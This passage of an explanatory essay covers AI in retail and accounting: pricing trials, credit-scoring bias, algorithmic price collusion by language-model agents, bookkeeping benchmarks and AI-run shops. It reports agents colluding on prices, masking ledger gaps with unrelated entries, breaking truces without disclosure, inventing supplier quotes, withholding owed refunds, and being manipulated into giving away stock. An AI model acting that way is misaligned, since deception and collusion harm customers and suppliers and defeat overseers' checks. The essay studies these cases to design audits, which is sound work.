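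Nobody has shown that this accounts for Zillow's loss, and the company had also deliberately raised its offers. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Zillow added that the business would have needed too much capital to reach a profitable size, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Employees, competitors and business partners told Bloomberg Businessweek that the way Zillow used the software did more harm than the software did. Competitors have an interest in that explanation, but Redfin's caution in March suggests that others saw the danger. An estate agent's own price for each house would have given Zillow a second opinion before it bought the house, instead of 84 days later.

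### How long a trial takes

Zillow could not easily tell its own mistakes from changes in the market. A controlled trial separates the two, because both groups of customers face the same weather and the same rivals. Suppose the coat retailer tests a new version of its pricing strategy by showing the old version's prices to a random half of its website's visitors and the new version's to the other half. One visitor in five buys a coat at about 55 dollars, which leaves a profit of 50 dollars after selling costs. The other four bring in nothing, so profit averages 10 dollars per visitor, with a standard deviation of 20 dollars.

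With n visitors in each group, chance alone makes the two averages differ with a standard deviation of 20 × √(2/n). The retailer wants at most a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Statisticians call these the significance level and the power. To meet both, the real difference has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of those standard deviations, which gives

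n = 2 × 2.8² × variance / effect², or about 15.7 × variance / effect²

The variance is 20², or 400, so the retailer needs about 6,300 visitors per group to detect a change of one dollar.

| Change in profit per visitor | Visitors per group | Days at 100 a day per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 dollars | 25,100 | 251 |
| 1 dollar | 6,300 | 63 |
| 2 dollars | 1,600 | 16 |
| 5 dollars | 250 | 3 |

The retailer has only 70 days of winter left, so a trial to detect a one-dollar change would last almost until spring. Big mistakes show up sooner. If the retailer values each unsold coat at the 20 dollars it will sell for after the winter, the 75-dollar price costs it about 2 dollars per visitor. Profits measured this way also vary less, so a trial needs about 650 visitors per group and takes a week.

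If the retailer checks the figures every few days and stops the test as soon as the difference is significant, ten evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. The retailer should fix the length of the test in advance or use a stricter threshold for each check.

Trials in shops need more customers than trials that can assign each customer separately. A shop can't put two prices on one coat, so the retailer has to assign whole shops to each version. Visitors to the same shop share a neighbourhood and its competitors, so their purchases tend to be correlated. If 6,280 visitors come from ten shops and that correlation is only 0.01, they provide as much information as about 860 independent visitors.

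The 5% and 80% are research conventions, and a retailer can often accept weaker evidence. If both versions cost the same to run and neither looks dangerous, the retailer loses nothing by picking either one when they are equally good, so it could choose whichever is ahead after ten days. With 1,000 visitors per group and a true difference of one dollar, it would pick the better version about 87% of the time and have 60 days of winter left to use it. However, a trial this short can't show whether customers will learn to wait for January price cuts.

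### What happens to rejected applicants

A bank that turns an applicant away never learns whether she would have repaid. If its scoring system wrongly rejects, say, everyone who has recently changed jobs, the bank loses good customers, but the mistake causes no bad loans that would reveal it. The bank trains the next version of the system only on loans it approved, so the mistake can last for years.

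Lenders also overrate their scoring systems if they test them only on people they accepted. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, ran a simulation in which they knew every applicant's outcome. When they tested the scoring system on previously accepted applicants, the share of bad loans among those it approved appeared to be 1.4%. Among new applicants, the share was 21%.

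They also had real data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of 39,579 loans Monedo granted in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those loans went bad. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of selection. Monedo accepted about 69% of the other applications in the data, so even if loans to all the rejected applicants had gone bad, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The random loans may come from a different period or a different mix of applicants.

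Lenders often fill the gap by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. But if past rejections depended on something missing from the data, such as a loan officer's impression, the guess relies entirely on expert judgement that nobody can test, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out. Kozodoi and colleagues found that guessing improved the scoring only modestly. Estimating how the system would perform on all applicants, and using that estimate to decide how many to accept, helped more and raised profit by about 8%.

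The bank could instead find out by lending to a few of the people it would normally reject. Karlan and Zinman persuaded a South African lender to do this, as they report in *Expanding Credit Access* (2007). Its managers suspected that the branches were too strict. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer randomly selected some of the marginal ones for them to approve. The officers approved only 53% of those selected, because their pay discouraged risk. The extra loans seem to have made money, though substantially less than ordinary loans. But the lender charged 200% interest a year, which covers many defaults, and its loans ran for only four months, so it soon had the results.

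An ordinary bank earns less on each loan, say 300 dollars if the borrower repays, and loses 3,000 on a default. Lending is profitable if fewer than about 9% of borrowers default (300/3,300). The bank approves 200 randomly chosen marginal applicants.

| True default rate | Result on the 200 loans | Rate the bank would typically observe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gain of 27,000 dollars | 2% to 8% |
| 15% | Loss of 39,000 dollars | 10% to 20% |

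If the default rate is 5%, the bank discovers that it gives up 135,000 dollars for every 1,000 such people it turns away. If the rate is 15%, the bank loses 39,000 dollars confirming that its rule is right. If the true rate is close to 9%, 200 loans won't show whether the rule is right, but the bank loses little whether it lends to these people or turns them away. The bank learns nothing about applicants it considered hopeless, and borrowers who default damage their credit records.

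Retailers have a milder form of the problem. If a shop sells its last medium-sized coat on Wednesday, its records for Thursday show no sales of that size, however many customers asked for one. Zillow was better placed than a bank, because sale prices are public in most American states. When owners declined its offers, it could have looked up what their houses later sold for.

### Profit at the customers' expense

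Suppose that only one other shop in town sells similar coats and that it uses pricing software too. If both shops keep their prices high, both earn more and their customers pay more. Economists compare such prices with the competitive price, at which neither shop could earn more today by changing its own price alone. They call any price above that supracompetitive.

Each shop could earn more for a week by undercutting the other, but the other would probably respond. Let H be a shop's weekly profit while both prices are high, D its profit in the week when it undercuts, and C its weekly profit once both compete. If a shop values next week's profit at δ times this week's, and expects a price cut to end the high prices for good, it does better to keep its price high when

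δ ≥ (D − H) / (D − C)

With H = $50,000, D = $65,000 and C = $35,000, the threshold is 0.5. Most companies value next week's profit almost as highly as this week's, so two shops that expect retaliation can both keep prices high without talking to each other.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that simple learning programs can end up doing this by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a value for every price in every situation, such as each combination of last week's prices. After each period it updates the value of the price it has just charged:

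new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing programs that nobody had told to cooperate reached prices above the competitive level. They did this by learning to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. But such programs need long training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

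The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stephanie Assad and her co-authors (2024) found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors used it. If the software merely forecast demand better, a station should have gained from it whatever its neighbours did. The pattern is more consistent with weaker competition, though we can't tell from margins alone how the programs arrived at their prices.

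### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need long training in a particular market. Fish and her co-authors had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. One version of the instructions included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions, and under the first, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have.

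In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment, using the first version, with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The product cost $1 to make, and the competitive price was $1.47. The agents charged $1.79 on average, while a monopolist would have charged $1.92. Each firm earned 22% more than it would have at competitive prices, so a company that monitored only its profit would have counted this as a success.

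Real competitors are seldom so alike. Keppo and colleagues ran agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied one feature at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to value future profit | 22% |
| One of these and one told to care only about the present | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
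| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three agents | 36% |
| Four agents | 11% |
| Five agents | 3% |

In most of these markets, prices fell when the sellers differed or when there were more of them. But three agents charged more than two did, and the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. A retailer with a dozen rivals probably has less to worry about than one with two. These results come from a simple artificial market, and an agent told to ignore the future isn't quite the same as an impatient company.

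The way a company connects a model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that read the raw list of past prices and chose one price every period kept prices high. Agents that read a summary of their own results every 25 periods, then spread their choices over several prices, moved towards the competitive level. The two arrangements differ in several respects, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

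Most of the older learning programs also became competitive in that market, but slowly. Those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods. With one price a day, 100,000 periods take 274 years, so competition would come too late to help today's customers.

### Is this collusion?

Fish and colleagues call their result algorithmic collusion, using the term broadly for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues find much the same behaviour but avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law, where a case usually depends on an agreement between companies.

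A narrower economic definition of collusion requires the sellers to reward high prices and punish low ones. The agents in the GPT-4 experiment behaved as if they did. But prices can also stay high without punishment. In the winner-takes-all market, two copies of a standard program called UCB kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profit and doesn't observe the rival's price, so it can't identify a price cut to punish. The result counts as collusion under the broad definition but is closer to a failure to learn under the narrow one. Customers pay too much either way, so Keppo and colleagues would measure prices and leave the programs' reasoning aside.

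Some harm doesn't involve competing sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which a shopping platform and the sellers on it separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Consumers end up worse off even though the platform and the sellers have made no agreement.

### What to measure besides profit

The retailer can start by splitting any rise in profit into the part that comes from higher prices and the part that comes from higher sales. Suppose the software raises the coat price from 55 to 65 dollars and weekly sales fall from 1,000 to 900. Profit after selling costs rises from 50,000 to 54,000 dollars. The higher price adds 9,000 and the lost sales take away 5,000, so the whole gain comes from customers paying more. There may be an innocent explanation, such as colder weather or better coats. If there isn't, the retailer should look at how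 its software reacts to competitors.

It could use the same regression as Fish and her co-authors, which estimates how far an agent's price depends on its own and its rival's previous prices. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, an agent raised or lowered its price by about 10 cents for each dollar the rival had just moved, compared with 2 cents under the other instructions. In a real town, however, both shops may cut prices because of the same warm week, which could look in the regression like one shop reacting to the other.

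Testing a copy of the system avoids the problem. The retailer loads last week's records, changes only the rival's price from $75 to $60, and lets the copy set prices for the next few weeks. If the copy matches the cut and stays low while the rival does, that is ordinary competition. If it drops far below the price that would earn the most that week and then climbs back to $75, that looks more like punishment.

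With language models, a monitor can also edit the agent's notes. When Fish and colleagues replaced them with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so such notes affect prices. But searching the notes for suspicious words would find little, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Asking the model is no more useful: when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered no.

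Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover more than the prompt and the model. For the coats, the monitor would record whether the agent sees rivals' prices, whether it reads raw figures or a summary, and how often it acts. The monitor would repeat the tests whenever one of these changes, because a technician could reformat the sales history without thinking of it as a change in pricing strategy.

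Companies can also measure what happens to their customers. In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman surveyed the marginal applicants six to twelve months later. Those the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and went hungry less often, but reported more stress and depression. The lender's repayment records could not have shown any of this. A retailer can more cheaply track what customers pay for comparable coats and how many leave without buying one.

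A company that profits from high prices has little reason to run such tests unless someone can hold it to account for the result. It also sees only its own side of the market. A competition authority that collects prices from many towns can compare places where one shop uses pricing software with places where every shop does, as Assad and her co-authors did with petrol stations.

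## How reliably does AI keep books and run a business?

A company can test how well an AI system keeps its books, because an accountant can usually work out the right answers in advance. The system needs less checking if it makes fewer mistakes and they are easier to spot. Running a business is harder to grade, so researchers have put AI agents in charge of real and simulated shops and watched what happened.

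### Month-end tasks in 2026

One of the most detailed bookkeeping tests is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts and training data, and Ramp, which sells finance software. Nine models each attempted 160 tasks eight times, all drawn from the month-end close of ten invented companies. Accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks, planted contradictions in the files, and listed about 14 things that a correct answer to each task must contain. A model typically had to find and read about seven files and then, for example, reconcile two ledgers or calculate an expense that had not yet been billed.

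| Measure | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of requirements met | Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% |
| Tasks fully right at least once in eight tries | Muse Spark 1.1 | 21.5% |
| Tasks fully right in all eight tries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6% |

If a model gets a task right in only some of eight tries, it is of little use to a company that can't tell which answers are right. The most consistent model got only about four of the 160 tasks right in all eight tries, and for 58% of the tasks, no model found a full solution in any try.

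These figures aren't error rates for everyday bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks had defeated three leading models. They also left out tasks in which a model would need to ask someone a question, as a junior accountant often does. Mercor, which sells training data, stands to gain from their conclusion that progress will mainly require better models, including accounting-specific training. An AI judge marked the answers, but it agreed with human experts on 97% of 1,687 requirements, so bad marking can't explain the low scores. Stronger models released since July would probably do better.

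The work wasn't especially cheap either. With a limit of 50 dollars per task, Fable 5 spent 32 dollars on average, about the price of half an hour of an accountant's time at 60 dollars an hour. Muse Spark 1.1 spent about 5 dollars and scored less than four percentage points lower. Under a given limit, models tended to score worse on the tasks where they spent more, because those tasks were harder. A retailer could therefore have a person start by checking the tasks where its agent spent unusually large amounts. Benchek and colleagues didn't test spending as a warning sign, but a company could easily try it on old tasks with known answers.

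### Two records that agree and are both wrong

In one practice task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's general ledger with its record of advances, which are costs the firm pays on behalf of clients and recovers later. The model found a balance of zero in both, reported that they agreed, and corrected three labels on items worth $2,950. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an expense when they should have been recorded as advances. The records matched because the fees were missing from both. The model had never opened the document that determined how to treat them.

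The coat retailer's missing write-down is the same kind of error. The stock list and the ledger both show 600,000 dollars, so reconciling them shows no difference, as with any error that is in both records.

Benchek and colleagues also classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model, and none of the 74 came from misusing software. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied the wrong rule. Fable 5, for instance, accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released 15,000 dollars that the donor had restricted. Such an entry still balances, so it can be harder to notice than a failed software command, which usually leaves an error message.

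Better average accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose an old system makes 200 errors a month and the company's reconciliations catch 150 of them. A new system makes only 60, mostly because it makes fewer crude mistakes, and the reconciliations catch just 20. Total errors fall by 70%, but the number left in the books falls only from 50 to 40. The reviewers now see 20 exceptions a month instead of 150 and may conclude that they can stop looking. When the retailer plants errors to test its checks, it should include some that leave the records in agreement, such as coats valued at list price in both the stock list and the ledger.

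### A year of closing the same books

APEX-Accounting starts each task from books prepared by the experts. In a real company, an AI system would start each month from its own earlier work. Penrose, a New York company that sells accounting software, tested this in the summer of 2025 with its benchmark AccountingBench. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the benchmark used a year of finances from a real subscription software business to measure how well popular models could close the books. Penrose compared the models' results with a qualified accountant's.

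In Penrose's experiment, the strongest models were more than 95% accurate in the first months but less than 85% by the end of the year. When the books and the bank balance disagreed, some models added unrelated transactions to make up the difference. The reconciliation then passed, although the books were now wrong in two places. Lee's *AI In Accounting*, an article from an accounting firm, treats the experiment as a reason for caution before handing critical work to AI. Penrose has an interest in making general-purpose models look unfit for accounting, and the models it tested are now several generations old. But newer models could still lose accuracy over the year and cover discrepancies with unrelated transactions, because both problems arise from the way a company closes its books each month.

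Suppose the retailer's bank account holds 40,000 dollars less than its books show. An agent told to make the two match can look for the cause, or it can add a payment of 40,000 dollars from somewhere else in the records. Both bring the difference to zero, so when the agent has the second option, a difference of zero is not evidence that it found the cause. The retailer could require a document from outside the company, such as a line on the bank's statement, for every item that closes a gap, and have ordinary software reject items without one. It could also count how many gaps the agent closed with a single item of exactly the right size. A person should read those items, although some will be genuine.

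Errors also carry over, because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance:

closing balance = opening balance + this month's entries

If customers return 200 unworn coats in January and the agent records the refunds but does not add the coats back to the stock records, the books understate the stock by 10,000 dollars, at 50 dollars a coat. Even if every February entry is correct, the February balance will still be 10,000 dollars too low, and someone who checks only that month's entries will not find the error. If the agent uses January as a model for later months and returns stay at the same level, the gap reaches 60,000 dollars by the end of June. To find the error, the retailer has to check the opening balance by counting the coats in the warehouse. A count every three months would limit the gap to 30,000 dollars.

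Balances should also come from ordinary software that adds up the entries. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports on FinBalance, a test in which models turned source documents into journal entries and then into a balance sheet. The models' balance sheets differed significantly from those the researchers calculated from the models' own entries. An accountant who reads only the balance sheet would be reviewing figures that don't come from the books. ERP News also reports a gap between performance on single tasks and on a whole process, in a separate benchmark by the accounting-software company DualEntry.

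### Accountants who use AI at work

Most companies that use AI for bookkeeping keep accountants involved, and the best evidence on how that works comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company that sells AI-based accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to the main results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time (about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week) from data entry to work such as advising clients.

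The firms also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, according to CFO Dive. Trullion, a software company, reports that their ledgers became 12% more detailed. For the coat retailer, more detail might mean recording rent, heating and cleaning separately instead of as one cost of running the shops, which helps managers see where money goes. Neither figure measures how many entries were correct.

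The sample is also unusual. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on the economist's blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, points out that nine of the surveyed accountants worked for a firm that partnered with the researchers and that nearly all the others used that firm's software. People who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so they are probably missing from the survey. Even in this group, 62% worried about errors, CFO Dive reports.

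The junior accountants were more likely than their seniors to accept output marked as uncertain, and they also gained less from the software, Stanford GSB reports. So a warning helps catch an error only if the person who sees it knows how to respond. A firm could send low-confidence entries straight to senior staff, but its juniors would then get less practice with the entries they find hard. MIT Sloan, Xie's school, raises much the same question about future accountants that George Botic raised about future auditors.

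### A real shop with an AI manager

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. It lost money in the first phase. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic found that it ignored profitable opportunities that a human manager would have taken.

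Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering, though it still had to ask a person before buying anything. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

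The new AI manager, Seymour Cash, helped much less. It set sales targets, and all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. If a cube costs the shop 60 dollars and sells for 100, a 20% discount still leaves a profit of 20 dollars, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the cube loses 60. Tracking only discounts would have made it seem that the shop had become stricter, so a better measure would add up everything the shop gives away.

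The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. A log of only the refusals would have made the manager look like a working control. Anthropic notes that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, much like the AI judges that make correlated errors. Neither flagged a problem with a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. The manager cancelled the plan after a member of staff told them about the law.

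Customers who tried to cheat the shop were more dangerous than ordinary ones. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases, and the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A retailer that tests its agent only with honest customers would learn little about this risk.

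### Bigger shops, real losses

Andon Labs had seven vending machines and just over $14,000 in total sales by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Its co-founder Lukas Petersson was very satisfied with the machine at Anthropic a year after it started. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Petersson has a company to promote, and a vending machine in a friendly office doesn't have to compete for customers.

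Andon Labs took on a harder project in April 2026, when it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, another agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent received $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It hired two people to serve customers. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish account based on reporting by The New York Times, says that mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. The agent also ordered 1,000 paper toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale.

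bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that the shop lost about 13,000 dollars early on. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about 500 dollars a day to break even. Rent is about 250 dollars a day, and one employee costs roughly 180 for eight hours. That leaves 70 dollars, so the estimate is plausible only if "earn" means income after paying for goods. An accountant can check this in a minute without knowing anything about the model.

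Slashdot, citing SFGATE, reports that a visitor in September found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm did better in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but many new cafés are busy at first, particularly after newspaper coverage. New shops run by people often lose money too, and the company has no comparable shop with a human manager. These trials are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes an agent makes than of whether it earns more or less than a person would.

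### Profit and conduct in a simulated business

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, which lets it repeat the same year many times. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs (Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains the rules). Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and reached just over $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, TechFeed reports.

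In another version, called the Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Opus 5 faced two rivals there, and the agents sometimes agreed to stop undercutting each other.

| Model | Money at the end, dollars | Truces broken, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | About 3,200 | 1 |

TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week. The model also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model invented competing quotes in negotiations with suppliers and took part in price coordination, even though it had recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal. None of this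 is visible in the final balance, which is higher when the business doesn't pay refunds it owes.

Other models behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed no sign of the deception found in its predecessors, though it still joined some price cartels, and that it earned less. The newer Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, but its source is Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. A retailer therefore can't judge from profits whether its agent cheats.

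It is uncertain how much of this would happen in a real business. No real customer loses money in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a game. Anthropic's own tests found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. According to TechFeed, Petersson responds that nobody has established that AI models can tell a simulation from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. The real shop in Anthropic's office had the opposite problem and gave customers too much. Sensible refund rules therefore need a minimum as well as a maximum.

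The retailer can check conduct more directly by comparing what its agent writes with what is on file. If the purchasing agent tells a coat supplier that a competitor has offered 52 dollars, the inbox should contain that offer. If 40 customers reported torn seams in January, each should have received a refund, a repair or a stated reason for refusing. Ordinary software can count the cases where something is missing, and a person can read them.

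The agents in the Arena could also write to a simulated management, but TechRepublic reports that every message received the same automatic reply, which promised no action. A retailer that gives its agent a way to contact management needs someone to read the messages, and that person needs the authority to stop a sale while reading them.

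## Who answers for a wrong accounting entry?

An AI agent can prepare the coat retailer's accounts, but it can't sign them. If the coats stay in the books at 600,000 dollars and the mistake comes out in March, investors and lenders will ask a person how it happened. Being accountable means that this person must explain the decision to anyone entitled to ask and may face consequences for it.

Regulators mostly hold that the company and its officers answer for the accounts, whatever produced the figures. Some accounting scholars think humans and AI have to share accountability. Others would hold the provider accountable when a system is too opaque for its users to understand.

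Accountants are often unsure who is responsible for an AI system's errors. For *Ethical and Data Privacy Risks in AI-Driven Accounting*, Akin, Wilczkowska and Akin (2026) interviewed 24 accountants in the Bristol and Bath area. Several described responsibility as shared among accountants, managers and IT staff. Some said that the final decision was still theirs, which was stressful when they couldn't see how the system had reached its output. In a follow-up survey of the same 24 people, those who rated their firm's accountability measures highly also felt more responsible. The sample is small and local, and the answers are self-reported. The paper also reports a significant difference between accountants with more and less AI experience, but this result looks doubtful because, if the two groups were equal in size, the test statistic is exactly the value expected when there is no difference.

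The case for holding the retailer responsible is that it chose the forecast, set its goal, decided to value stock with it and keeps the savings. Its finance chief may not understand the model, but finance chiefs have always signed for work they didn't do themselves, such as counting coats in a warehouse. They rely on procedures for that work and answer for whether the procedures were good enough.

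### Can a machine share accountability?

Lehner and colleagues based their argument for sharing responsibility on other people's research. They searched 148 journals for articles from 2015 to 2020 and narrowed 2,472 results to 138. From these they took 1,671 short passages about decisions made with AI or very large data sets. Five authors and two assistants sorted the passages into five challenges: objectivity, privacy, transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Two outside academics then spent a two-day workshop looking for flaws. The method is good for finding out what worried accounting scholars before 2021, but it involved no tests of AI systems. Lehner and colleagues present the result as interpretation and don't claim that it is universally true.

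They then applied the psychologist James Rest's model, which divides ethical decisions into four components. Moral awareness means noticing that a decision can help or harm others, and moral judgement means working out what is right. Moral motivation is the will to do it even against one's own interests, and moral character is the strength to carry it through. An accountant with all four qualities notices that an inflated value would mislead the bank that lends against the coats. She works out that 55 dollars is the honest price, accepts that the write-down may cost her a bonus, and enters it although her boss has asked her to wait.

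Lehner and colleagues argue that AI alone lacks these preconditions. In their view it has no true agency, because people set its goals and conditions. A forecast built to bring in cash gives no weight to the bank's interests unless somebody adds them. Newer systems complicate this a little. In the simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5 showed what looks something like awareness when it recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal, but it took part anyway.

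AI's lack of agency seems to be a reason to hold only humans accountable, though the authors conclude from it that humans and AI need to share accountability. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but consultants who questioned GPT-4 mostly got more arguments for its first answer. A model also can't bear consequences, because it has no salary, licence or freedom to lose. The retailer can retrain it or switch it off, but that is a repair at the retailer's expense. If assigning some responsibility to the software reduces the accountant's share, nobody answers for the software's part.

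On a more charitable reading, sharing accountability with the AI may mean sharing it with developers and data suppliers, which is much easier to defend. The paper repeatedly points to the people behind an algorithm, such as those who chose its criteria and training data, and says that humans must always control how AI decisions take effect. It also suggests that companies set up a committee to oversee and audit their AI.

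*Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (Li and Freeborn, 2025) treats accountability as something that emerges from a network of people, organisations, rules and software. This fairly describes how the coat error arose, since the forecast, the accounting rule and the hurried accountant all contributed. But an investor can't question a network and a court can't fine one, so someone still has to decide which people in it must answer for which part.

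### If the system is too opaque to check

Lehner and colleagues also cite research that would hold the provider responsible, rather than management and the auditors, when an algorithm is extremely hard to understand. The reasoning is that designers who shut users out of a decision have in effect taken it over. This has some appeal for a small retailer that rents its forecast from a supplier who won't reveal how the forecast is made.

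But Lehner and colleagues cite the business ethicist Kirsten Martin's objection that if complexity excused companies, they would have a motive to create complex systems. They would also have a motive to buy them. Suppose a clear forecast and an opaque one each cost a retailer 20,000 dollars a year, and each causes 10,000 dollars a year in valuation losses on average. The clear one costs the retailer 30,000 dollars in total. If opacity moves the losses to the provider, the opaque one costs the retailer only 20,000, so a sensible retailer would buy it.

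A provider who anticipated this would charge 30,000 for the opaque forecast, and the advantage would disappear. But claims from customers who have stopped checking are hard to predict. And a finance chief who avoids personal penalties by choosing an opaque tool benefits whatever the company pays for it.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a similar incentive in tax. People could design AI systems whose owners nobody can trace, so that the income goes untaxed. He would generally assign a traceable system to its originator and let the first party to take control of an untraceable one keep it, with a bounty if necessary. Owners who hid their link to a system would then risk losing it.

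The provider can still have duties to the retailer, such as warning that the model was not trained on prices below 70 dollars or giving notice of an update. The contract normally determines how much the retailer can recover if the provider fails in these duties. Software providers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the limit is one year's fees of 20,000 dollars, the retailer would bear at least 80,000 dollars of a 100,000-dollar loss, even if the provider admitted full responsibility.

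### When nobody controlled the figure

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. He thinks responsibility requires control, meaning that a person knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

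A machine that continues to learn after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and this causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings, and the building's operators didn't decide it either. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He argues that society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

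The gap is smaller in accounting than in Matthias's example, because several people usually handle a figure before it reaches the published accounts. The coat forecast seems to fit his description, since nobody chose 75 dollars and nobody could have worked it out from the program's code. But somebody decided to value stock with a sales forecast, somebody closed the books without looking at January's sales, and both had control over what they did. Matthias himself allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning.

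When several people handle a figure, it also becomes more likely that the blame will fall unfairly on the person closest to the error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure and so protect the technology.

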